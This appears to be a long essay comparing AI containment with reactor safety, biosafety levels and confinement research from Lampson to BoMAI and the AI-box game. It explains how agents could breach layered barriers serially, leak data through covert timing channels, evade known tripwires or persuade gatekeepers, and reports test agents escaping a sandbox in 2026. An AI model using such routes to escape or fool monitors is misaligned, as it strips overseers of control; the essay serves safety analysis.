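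The seawall at Fukushima was adequate for the wave its designers chose. A sandbox tested against last year's model likewise has a design limit, though the developer may not know what it is. The old committee wanted unfamiliar reactors kept far from people until they had a track record. AI developers could similarly test a new frontier model with the least possible connection to the outside world and relax that restriction only as evidence accumulates. The reactor rules also required applicants to prove their case before they built anything. AI has no regulator with comparable powers, but a developer could still require such proof from its own staff.

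Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities works badly for AI because a capable agent, unlike a reactor, can search for a weakness that the barriers share. Molten fuel damages whatever is underneath it. An agent that is trying to get past a barrier, or is merely blocked by one from getting a high score, can try one approach after another and keep whatever works. Suppose again that each of three barriers fails once in 100 attempts, and that a breached barrier stays open. In the reactor calculation, all three had to fail on the same occasion. The agent can breach them one at a time, which takes an average of about 100 attempts each, or 300 in total instead of a million.

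This calculation assumes that nobody notices a breach. If staff or an automatic check detects the first breach and ends the run, the agent has to start again, and layers regain much of their value. So detection probably matters more for AI than in the simple reactor calculation. Detection also must not fail for the same reasons as the barriers it monitors.

Reactor designers also had the advantage of knowing the most an accident could release, because they could calculate the total stock of fission products from the reactor's power and running time. An AI system has no comparable stock from which to calculate the most harm it could do. Restricting what the system can reach does put some limit on the damage, but only as long as the containment holds.

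The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because physics set an upper limit on the release but people still had to choose which accident to prepare for. Mazuzan and Walker describe the maximum credible accident as a compromise between planning for the worst conceivable accident, which would have required putting reactors hundreds of miles from towns, and trusting every safeguard to work, which would have allowed reactors on any site. Regulators could never be sure they had thought of everything, and the history of the industry suggests they missed some possibilities.

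### Yudkowsky and Soares on reactors

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use reactors to argue that controlling a very capable AI would be harder than anything engineers have managed so far. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives their thesis as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". Adler's review of the book describes several "curses", or features that make an engineering problem unforgiving, which they take from space probes and nuclear reactors. Reactors illustrate four of these, because they can change very fast, have a narrow margin for error, run on a process that amplifies itself, and are complicated.

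The physics behind the first three involves delayed neutrons. In uranium fuel, about 0.65% of the neutrons come out seconds or even a minute after the split, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, come out almost at once. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last by less than that fraction, the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for people and machinery to control. Above that threshold, it can grow on prompt neutrons alone. If growth is 1% per generation, less than half a percentage point above the threshold, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by about 1.0034 each generation. With a prompt generation lasting a ten-thousandth of a second, the power rises about thirtyfold in a tenth of a second, or 1,000 generations, unless something in the reactor counteracts it. That is too fast for any operator to control.

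Yudkowsky and Soares think a self-improving AI could have a threshold of this kind, and that nobody knows where it is. Fission engineers knew where their threshold was. That difference makes the comparison more worrying for AI if such a threshold exists, but it isn't evidence that one does. Physicists had measured how neutrons multiply before they built the first reactor, but AI systems that help build better AI systems have to wait for experiments, computer chips and people, and how much those delays slow self-improvement is an open question.

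The space probes illustrate the other half of the argument, that some problems have to be solved on the first try. Adler gives the example of a Mars landing, whose conditions engineers can only approximate until the craft enters the atmosphere. In the authors' view, an AI too weak to escape is likewise only an approximation of one that could escape.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, responds to the book's use of Chernobyl as one of many examples of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. He replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's mass starvation, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists further critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories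 of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the matter still open.

Shariatmadari's reply addresses the book's record of ignored warnings but mostly not its engineering comparison. A better objection to that comparison is that AI developers don't have to go straight from a design on paper to the final system. They can build containers for weak agents, watch them fail with tolerable harm and repair them, which the designers of the first large reactors could do only to a limited extent. The value of this practice depends on how closely weak agents resemble strong ones. A container may hold a thousand times only because no agent inside it was able to find the way out. Its record is therefore good evidence about agents like those already tested, but becomes less reliable with each large jump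 in ability.

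## Pathogens and engineered organisms: laboratory levels, weakened strains and escapes

A microbe that escapes from a laboratory can multiply, unlike fission products, which decay after they leave a reactor. A few escaped cells may therefore matter as much as a large leak, and they may be impossible to recover. Microbiologists have long kept dangerous organisms behind physical barriers. In the 1970s they added a second form of containment by weakening the organism itself so that it would die if it got out.

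### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species, prompted the change. A researcher cuts a gene out of one organism, attaches it to a vector (a small piece of DNA that a cell will copy) and puts the vector into a host cell, which copies the gene as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that biologists knew well, but many strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

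In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), described the first as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Some of the signers had helped to invent the technique, so the request covered their own work too. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed".

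In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) counts 150 people there, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The researchers agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that researchers should make containment "an essential consideration in the experimental design" and match its strength to the estimated risk, with the strictest protection at the start. A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with genes from highly dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than 10 litres if the organisms could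 make something harmful.

The first Asilomar principle is almost exactly what Russell later asked of AI researchers, and Asilomar is a closer precedent than fusion. Gene-splicing experiments worked without containment, unlike fusion experiments, so biologists had to decide to make containment part of their field.

### Four levels of room

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, which requires the good habits of a hospital laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. In 1984 American health agencies published a similar scale for microbiology in general, and its biosafety levels are now used around the world.

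| Biosafety level | Typical organisms | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, clean benches, no food |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Limited access; ventilated cabinets for work that throws up droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, the SARS virus | Air that flows inward, double doors, all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola and Lassa viruses | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, filtered exhaust, sterilised waste, showers on leaving |

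The choice of level depends mostly on how ill an organism has made people, how it has spread, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. A newly engineered organism has no such history, so the 1976 guidelines required safeguards at least as strict as those for its most hazardous parent.

### A limit of one in 100 million

Biological containment had its own scale, EK1 to EK3, named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had been kept in laboratories for decades and no longer settles in a healthy gut. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with a vector that could not easily move to other bacteria. At EK2, scientists had to disable the system further, so that a gene on the vector would survive outside special laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than one in 100 million. *Appendix I* of the 2002 edition of the guidelines still gives that figure and counts as escape both the survival of the organism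 and the transfer of its recombinant DNA to another organism. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

Suppose a laboratory accident releases 1,000 bacteria that just meet the EK2 limit. The expected number of survivors is

1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.00001

or one survivor in 100,000 such accidents. Ten litres of dense culture, however, contain around 10¹³ bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 of them would survive. The limit is a proportion, so it protects people only if the quantities stay small, and that is a good reason to restrict the size of cultures. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that runs an agent millions of times behind a barrier that rarely fails.

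The rules set a level on both scales for each permitted experiment. Unsorted DNA from apes and monkeys, which might carry hidden viruses that infect people, required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Plant DNA usually required only P2 with EK1. Singer explains that each kind of barrier was a backup for the other. The two share fewer weaknesses than the generators at Fukushima did, because a torn glove or a broken fan does not make a weakened bacterium hardier. They are not wholly independent, since a careless laboratory could both leave a door open and mix up its strains.

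### χ1776, a bacterium built to die

At Asilomar, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed a mutant *E. coli* that would quickly destroy itself outside the laboratory, and Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that he volunteered to make it. He named the result χ1776. By January 1977 the NIH had certified it for EK2 work with either of two vectors, but nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

χ1776 needs diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall, which laboratories supply but which is scarce almost everywhere else. A cell that tries to grow without it bursts. It also needs thymine, one of the four letters of DNA. Curtiss's patent claims, which uspto.report reproduces, add that the bacterium can't survive bile salts, and it would meet those in anyone who swallowed it. DSMZ's *DSM 3804*, a German culture collection's entry for the strain, lists further weaknesses: ultraviolet light,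 traces of detergent, and a temperature of 37 °C, which is that of the human body.

Bacteria mutate, so a strain with a single fault may recover from it. If one cell in a million did so, ten litres of culture would contain millions of recovered cells. The patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same* describes a strain with faults in two sets of genes, *dap* and *asd*, both of which the cell needs to make diaminopimelic acid. If each recovered in one cell in a million, both would recover in one cell in a million million. The chance is lower still because the *asd* gene is missing altogether, and no small mutation can restore it.

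The price was a bacterium that grew slowly and died easily inside the laboratory too. A badly rinsed flask could ruin an experiment.

Berg and colleagues had warned that anyone relying on such "disarmed" hosts must first test them rigorously. But the strain never had to contain anything known to be dangerous. Participants at a June 1977 workshop agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered most of the required containment levels. In 1983 Talbot reported in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that ten years of work in thousands of laboratories, with millions of altered strains, had produced no demonstrated hazard. Curtiss himself came to think that K-12 experiments were harmless and called for easier rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. Most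 K-12 experiments are now exempt from the guidelines, according to a University of Utah fact sheet.

The precautions made sense in 1976, when nobody knew how dangerous the organisms were. The NIH conceded that year that confidence in its rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", and it then funded experiments to test the risk. The good record doesn't show how well the containers worked, because they probably held little that could have hurt anyone.

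### Three escapes

Laboratories that handle natural pathogens provide harsher tests of containment. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory whose rooms the World Health Organization had already found below its standards. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls, but a court was not persuaded, and the route remains uncertain. Hospital doctors identified the disease about two weeks after she fell ill. Parker died, her mother caught the virus and recovered, and the head of the laboratory took his own life.

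The SARS virus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, escaped from a national virology institute in Beijing in 2004. Researchers had apparently treated a batch of virus to kill it and then moved it from a level 3 laboratory to an ordinary one. Some of the virus was still alive. They had not properly checked that the treatment worked, although Berg and his colleagues had demanded such tests for organisms meant to be harmless 29 years earlier. A student fell ill in late March, and doctors recognised SARS only about four weeks later, after a nurse who had looked after her also became seriously ill. Nine people caught the disease, and the student's mother died.

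At Pirbright in southern England, a public research institute and a vaccine manufacturer worked with foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle, pigs and sheep. Each treated its waste water before sending it through a shared pipe to a final treatment plant. The water could still carry live virus, so the pipe was part of the containment system. By 2007 it was old and leaky, and the organisations responsible had argued for years about who should pay for a new one. Investigators thought that heavy rain had brought contaminated water to the surface and that lorries from a building site had carried the mud past nearby farms. The outbreak was first noticed in August, when a farmer's cattle fell sick. Genetic tests then matched the virus to a 1967 strain that survived only in laboratories. The outbreak reached eight farms, led to the slaughter of more than 1,500 animals and cost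 roughly £150 million.

Each of these organisms escaped by a route that laboratory staff weren't watching. At Pirbright, and probably at Birmingham, the virus left through the building's own services, such as drains and ducts. In Beijing, people carried the virus out themselves because they believed it was dead. Each escape was discovered when people or cattle fell ill. This should worry AI developers, because a sandbox also has connections to the outside, such as the software that delivers its updates, and developers may not think of them as part of the containment.

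### How often laboratories leak

Nobody has a reliable laboratory accident rate, because few countries collect both the number of accidents and the number of laboratories, workers or hours worked.

Existing counts of laboratory infections are hard to interpret. *Laboratory-Associated Infections* (Pike, 1976) collected 3,921 cases from several decades and could connect fewer than a fifth of them to a known accident, so in most cases nobody had noticed a barrier fail. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide, which is almost certainly far too low, because laboratories have little reason to publish their mistakes and a mild infection may look like ordinary flu.

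The United States requires reports of any theft, loss or release of pathogens on its list of the most dangerous ones. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. The reported incidents led to 11 infections, none of which spread to another person. These numbers are reassuring, but they cover only one country, and its rules are unusually strict.

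Governments can also hide an escape. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat until 1992. Since an accident on that scale can be concealed, an estimate of how often AI containers fail will need better evidence than voluntary disclosure.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but offered little that a search engine did not. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.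 Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

The policy turned the Asilomar principle of matching containment to risk into a set of conditions. Anthropic would test its models at regular intervals as they grew, and would pause training if a model reached a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready. It divided the safeguards into deployment measures, for models in customers' hands, and containment measures, for the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. The containment measures covered both theft of the weights and escape during internal use, but most of the detail was about theft. They were therefore mainly protection against outsiders, whereas a biosafety level is mostly meant to stop what is inside from getting out.

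Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. The new version kept risk assessment and made more of it public, in Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, but dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

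A biosafety level would mean very little if a laboratory could keep working with Ebola because a rival laboratory was about to do the same. Still, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have kept its original promise for long, since it had promised to stop its main business, alone, for as long as it took to put the safeguards in place. The 1974 pause held because everybody joined it, and it covered only two types of experiment for less than a year.

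The levels also differ in who assigns them. An NIH committee examined the data on χ1776 before anybody could use it for EK2 experiments, but Anthropic wrote its own scale and graded its own models. Gold writes in *What went wrong*, a CNN report of July 2026, that biologists who work with dangerous viruses follow strict rules against leaks, and that no such rules exist for AI agents. The contrast is fair for dangerous viruses, but recombinant DNA research was regulated less strictly. Talbot records that Congress passed none of the 16 bills its members introduced on the subject in 1977. The NIH rules bound institutions that took federal money, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. Some cities went further. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board that included a nurse, a social worker and a heating-oil dealer heard more than 75 hours of testimony before it let Harvard and MIT proceed.

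### The "AI lab leak" of 2026

After OpenAI's test agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, some security researchers began to speak of an "AI lab leak". IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports the phrase and says the comparison with COVID-19 is influencing the debate over regulation. It argues that an agent could be harder to contain than a pathogen because it needs only an open connection, rather than a host, a border and time.

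The escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright would be a better comparison than COVID-19, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The OpenAI agents got out through a flaw in software meant to let them install programs, much as the virus at Pirbright got out through a drain.

The strongest similarity between pathogens and powerful AI is that both may copy themselves. A virus that has infected a few travellers can't be recalled, and the same might be true of a model that had copied its weights to computers in several countries. But an agent that breaks into another company's server normally still runs on its developer's machines and acts through the connection. Its developer can stop it by shutting down the model, though this doesn't recover stolen passwords or repair damaged files. No laboratory could have shut down the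 smallpox virus in Birmingham in this way. An agent that did copy itself would also need access to large amounts of specialised hardware, because a frontier model can't run without it. The comparison with an epidemic therefore describes a possible future incident better than it describes what happened in July.

In another respect, the comparison makes AI look too safe, because microbes do not plan. Rules that depend on gloves and air pressure work partly because the organism is not trying to escape. Natural selection can find a way round a barrier, but it does so blindly, over many generations, and Curtiss could defeat it by deleting a gene. An AI agent can work out what is blocking it and try something else within seconds.

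Biologists can put Ebola at level 4 because they know what it has done to people, but AI developers need to contain a new model before they can test what it can do. Biologists had the same problem with recombinant DNA, and the rule about the most hazardous parent in the 1976 guidelines would translate fairly easily to AI. Developers would assume that every new model is at least as able to escape as the most capable one before it, and add a margin. The size of that margin would be hard to set, because adding one gene to a harmless bacterium changes less than a thousandth of its DNA, while a larger training run may change much more about what a model can do.

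### Could there be a disabled strain of AI?

AI developers have no agreed counterpart to χ1776, and in one respect they do the opposite of what Curtiss did. Gold notes that companies often remove a model's safeguards before a test to measure everything it can do. This is reasonable, because testing a weakened model would reveal little about what someone could do with the full one. But it means that the model is least restrained when containment depends entirely on the sandbox.

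The best candidate so far for an AI equivalent of a weakened strain is a model that never learned certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a fairly small language model. This had little effect on the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Like Curtiss's deleted gene, the missing knowledge was hard to restore. The model's ignorance persisted through further training on up to 300 million words or word fragments on the subject. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to use it, which a little retraining can often reverse.

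χ1776 dies outside the laboratory because it cannot get what it needs there, but the information that a filtered model lacks is abundant there. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, and an agent with a working internet connection could look for it. The model's weakness would therefore disappear at about the time the sandbox failed, which is when a second barrier is needed. Filtering may still be valuable against people who download a model and try to misuse it.

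A narrow subject is also easier to leave out of a model than a general skill. Few customers need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But the skills that help an agent break out of a sandbox are mostly those of a good programmer, such as finding mistakes in code, and customers pay for those skills.

A closer counterpart would be a model that depends on something only the laboratory can supply. Developers could, for example, encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular chips. A stolen or escaped copy would be useless elsewhere, just as χ1776 cannot survive without diaminopimelic acid. If the encryption held, this would limit copying, but it would not stop an agent from acting on outside systems while it stays on its developer's computers.

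## Designs for a sealed AI system, 1973 to 2020

Computer scientists were studying how to seal in a program decades before any AI system needed it. In 1973 Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, considered customers who run private data through someone else's software, such as a firm that uses another company's program to work out its taxes. An operating system can stop the program from reading files that the customer has not opened to it, but it is much harder to stop the program from passing on what it was allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave this difficulty its name, which is unrelated to the confinement of plasma in fusion.

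A customer can see when answers are wrong and ask for a refund, but Lampson noted that a leak usually leaves no sign.

### Lampson's leaks

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. A program with a memory can keep the data until its owner next runs the program, or it can write the data to a file that the owner can open. Lampson thought an operating system could block such routes with fairly ordinary techniques once someone had found them all. Finding them all is hard, because some routes come from features meant to keep data safe. For example, many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Each program can therefore tell whether the other has the file open, so one can signal the other by opening and closing it.

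The bill can also leak information, because the owner has to receive one and the program's behaviour affects the amount. One bit is the information a single yes-or-no answer can carry, so a bill that could come to any of 1,024 amounts could carry ten bits. Lampson estimated that a standard form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

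The hardest leaks to close are covert channels, which carry information although nobody built them for communication. A program doing heavy computation slightly slows other programs on the same computer, so it could send a message by varying its workload, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed. The channel is slow and noisy, but with suitable coding even a very faint signal eventually gets through reliably.

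Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because almost every program needs the operating system. His workable version allows a confined program to call other programs only if the customer trusts them or they are confined too. The customer, not the program, must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. To keep the program from leaking information through its effect on the computer's speed, the operating system holds it to a fixed pattern of work, slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity if necessary. Lampson conceded that this could use a lot of computing resources and suggested, as a less demanding option, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Later security researchers found that they could close the other channels with little loss of performance, but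 could close covert channels only by making the computer much slower.

He also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. (That is a limit on people inspecting a container, unlike the limit on programs that predict harm, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derived from computability theory.)

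The problem changes in two ways when the program is an AI system. Lampson's program has an owner outside waiting for the data, but an AI model under test may have nobody listening, in which case a faint signal in the computer's speed would reach no one. Covert channels become more serious when many copies run at once, and developers found test agents communicating in unintended ways in 2026. The greater change is that a powerful AI's ordinary answers may themselves do harm, and the person who reads them is exposed first. Lampson had no reason to worry about ordinary answers, because they went back to the customer who had supplied the data.

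### Systems that only answer questions

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing advanced AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak. He acknowledged that anyone who watches the simulation receives information from it, and that a simulation nobody can watch is pointless.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) turned this proposal into a confinement problem like Lampson's. The AI runs in a closed computing environment and may exchange only information that the people in charge have authorised, and covert channels count as escapes. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, assumed that the system might be far more intelligent than its keepers and hostile to them. He therefore wanted to begin with very little communication and favoured "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given more time and resources.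 For example, a team with 16 candidate designs for a battery could build all of them or ask the system which to build first. A good answer saves years of work, and the team loses little from a bad one because it was going to try that design anyway.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined a system that communicates more in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. The box cuts it off from networks and machinery but lets text pass in both directions. Operators can reset the oracle after a question, which makes it harder for the system to carry out a plan over many conversations. The three researchers did not assume that its goals would be good or trust the box alone, and they also discussed ways to shape those goals.

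Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as "strictly safer" than AI systems free to act, yet "not particularly safe", because people can fall into traps, give way to manipulation or come to depend on the answers. Dependence can develop even if the system has no bad intent, since staff who have received 500 correct answers may not check the next one carefully. The claim that an oracle is strictly safer holds when one compares the same system with and without its box, but it may fail if having a box encourages developers to build a system they would otherwise not have built.

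Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the available controls into two families, those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. He put four methods in the first family:

- boxing, which restricts the system's physical and informational contact with the world
- incentives, which give it reasons to cooperate
- stunting, which limits its abilities or the information it receives
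- tripwires, which shut it down when a check finds signs of danger

Only boxing is containment in the strict sense. Incentives work only if the system cares about what its keepers offer, so they depend on its cooperation. Stunting resembles Curtiss's weakened bacterium, and tripwires are a form of monitoring. Bostrom assumed a system that could outthink everyone guarding it, and he regarded all four methods as temporary aids. Unless people meant to keep such a system locked up forever, they would eventually have to get its motives right.

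### A container for tests

Earlier authors mostly imagined a box for keeping and using a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues wanted a box for testing, and they thought many of the earlier measures too burdensome for working researchers. Their container encloses a system of unknown abilities and motives, along with its test environment and the test records. Testers put in test material and receive observations they can trust.

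The same three researchers extended this work in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They wrote that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". It was meant to let developers work safely on systems with more robust properties, such as value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which it accepts correction. They also proposed security boundaries inside the container to keep the system from disabling its tripwires or learning which ones existed, because a capable system could avoid the tripwires it knew about.

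The guidelines described encouraging progress on the human side, citing Yampolskiy's proposals for limiting communication so that even a superintelligence could not trick an operator into something dangerous. They said that "essentially no work has been done" on preventing a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet, but that the tools of computer security should help a good deal.

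Later events supported that judgement. When OpenAI's test agents got out in July 2026, they used a flaw in software for installing programs and did not need to persuade anyone to release them. Lampson had started from the details of an operating system, but forty years later much of the writing on sealed AI was about how to talk to a superintelligence, and those details had received far less attention than they needed.

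### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), presented at a conference in 2020, contains the most exact of these designs, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. A computer and a human operator are in a sealed room whose walls block every known way for information to travel. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs an operating system mathematically proven to meet its specification. BoMAI displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a score between 0 and 1.

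Work proceeds in episodes of *m* steps. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

where each *r* is the score for one step of the current episode. Later episodes count for nothing. If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer first ends the episode, with a score of zero for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator leaves after six, having given a score of 0.5 each time. The total is 3, and nothing that happens outside the room can change it. A reinforcement-learning system that seeks reward beyond the current episode might gain by taking control of whatever supplies its score. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving with its answer in mind, and it gains nothing from that influence because its score is already fixed.

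This argument depends on BoMAI learning a correct model of its world, and Cohen and colleagues found a way it might not. The score BoMAI receives is also a number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory, BoMAI's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its score is what the operator gives it, and that its score is what the memory contains. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might expect a higher score from getting the operator to arrange some tampering after leaving the room.

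Their remedy is to bias how BoMAI weighs possible models of its world. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Tracking both the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. The paper proves that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches one as β approaches zero.

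The proof assumes that harmful models which predict well need more memory. The paper offers some evidence from existing learning programs, which tended to use more memory in larger environments. "Eventually" may also be a long time. For the period before then, the paper has only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn that an open door ends its rewards, and would learn this well before it knew enough to make plans about a world it never sees. The algorithm can't run on any real computer because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as a theoretical object from which practical designs might borrow.

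BoMAI is also the design most like nuclear fusion, because its rewards stop when the door opens, much as a fusion reaction stops when the plasma touches the wall. But physics stops the fusion reaction, whereas BoMAI's good behaviour depends on a programmed objective and a correct belief about it, so the design relies partly on alignment. This makes it hard to apply to current models. Training a model on a score shapes its behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the score becomes its objective, let alone that the objective is limited to the current episode.

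The sealed room also does not ensure true answers. BoMAI earns its score by convincing the operator, so correct answers win only as far as the operator can recognise them. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people who later found an answer to be faulty would be better at judging BoMAI's next proposal, and could use another episode to ask for the strongest case against that proposal. That seems a reasonable reply if the concern is an AI seizing power, but it does less to address the harm to someone who has already taken a badly designed drug.

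### How much 20 answers can carry

Several of these designs depend on limiting what the system may send out. Suppose that a sealed system answers 20 questions in a session, each with yes or no. Every answer doubles the number of different messages it could send, so the number of possible messages is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

and the session carries at most 20 bits. Plain text takes eight bits a character, so 20 bits is two and a half characters. The system can't send out an argument or a working program, and it certainly can't send out itself. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each would need 80 billion sessions.

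The 20-bit limit is easy to exceed by accident. If the system may also fail to answer, each question has three possible outcomes, and the session can carry any of 3²⁰, or nearly 3.5 billion, messages. If an observer can tell four different delays apart, the timing of each answer adds two bits, and the session can carry 60 bits instead of 20. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and his remedy applies. The container can release every answer at a fixed time and record a failure as "no". At 20 bits a day, repeated sessions also add up to 7,300 bits a year, or about 900 characters of text. Resetting the system between sessions makes it hard for the system to continue a message, unless the staff tell it what it said before.

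The number of bits in an answer does not measure the harm it can do, because a single wrong "yes" about the safety of a vaccine could kill people. The system can only choose among outcomes that the questioners have set up, so the protection is only as good as their list. With safe questions, every listed outcome is something people were prepared to try anyway.

Twenty bits can still be very useful. They are enough to pick one compound out of a million for a laboratory to test as a drug. The system could also write a mathematical proof of any length inside the container, where a separate program would check it and release only the verdict. Mathematicians would then learn from a single bit that a theorem is true, though not why. In both cases, people have defined the problem precisely and have a reliable way to check the answer.

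Most work can't be done in a session of 20 yes-or-no questions. A modest computer program of 1,000 lines, at 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, takes 320,000 bits, or 16,000 such sessions. An agent that repairs a customer's website could not work this way at all, because its job is to change things outside the container.

### The price of isolation

A system is useful because of its effects on the outside world, so isolating it reduces its useful effects along with its harmful ones. Lampson encountered this problem with total isolation, and Russell encountered it with boxing.

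Containment measures vary greatly in how much they reduce a system's usefulness. Releasing answers at a fixed time only delays them by a few seconds, but an agent that does research on the web is nearly useless without a network connection. Containment interferes less with tests than with most other uses, because the developer wants a measurement rather than finished work, although a test of web browsing still requires pages to browse.

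Most of these designs assume that the owner of a powerful AI would want to keep it sealed, and that the main difficulty would be the system's cleverness. Developers have instead sold agents with browsers, command lines and access to customers' accounts, without any AI tricking them into it. Customers pay more for an agent that can act, so an oracle that answers 20 questions a day would have to be extraordinarily good to compete.

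### Games with a gatekeeper

If a design lets the system send text to a person, containment depends partly on that person. The gatekeeper is the person who decides what the system may send or receive and, in the extreme case, whether to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky, who later wrote the book with Soares that compares AI to reactors, was arguing with people who said they could never be talked into releasing an AI, so he offered to play the AI himself.

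The two players type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and pays a small agreed sum after a loss. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Afterwards both players keep everything secret except the result. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down after the second game. In the first two games, the players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time.

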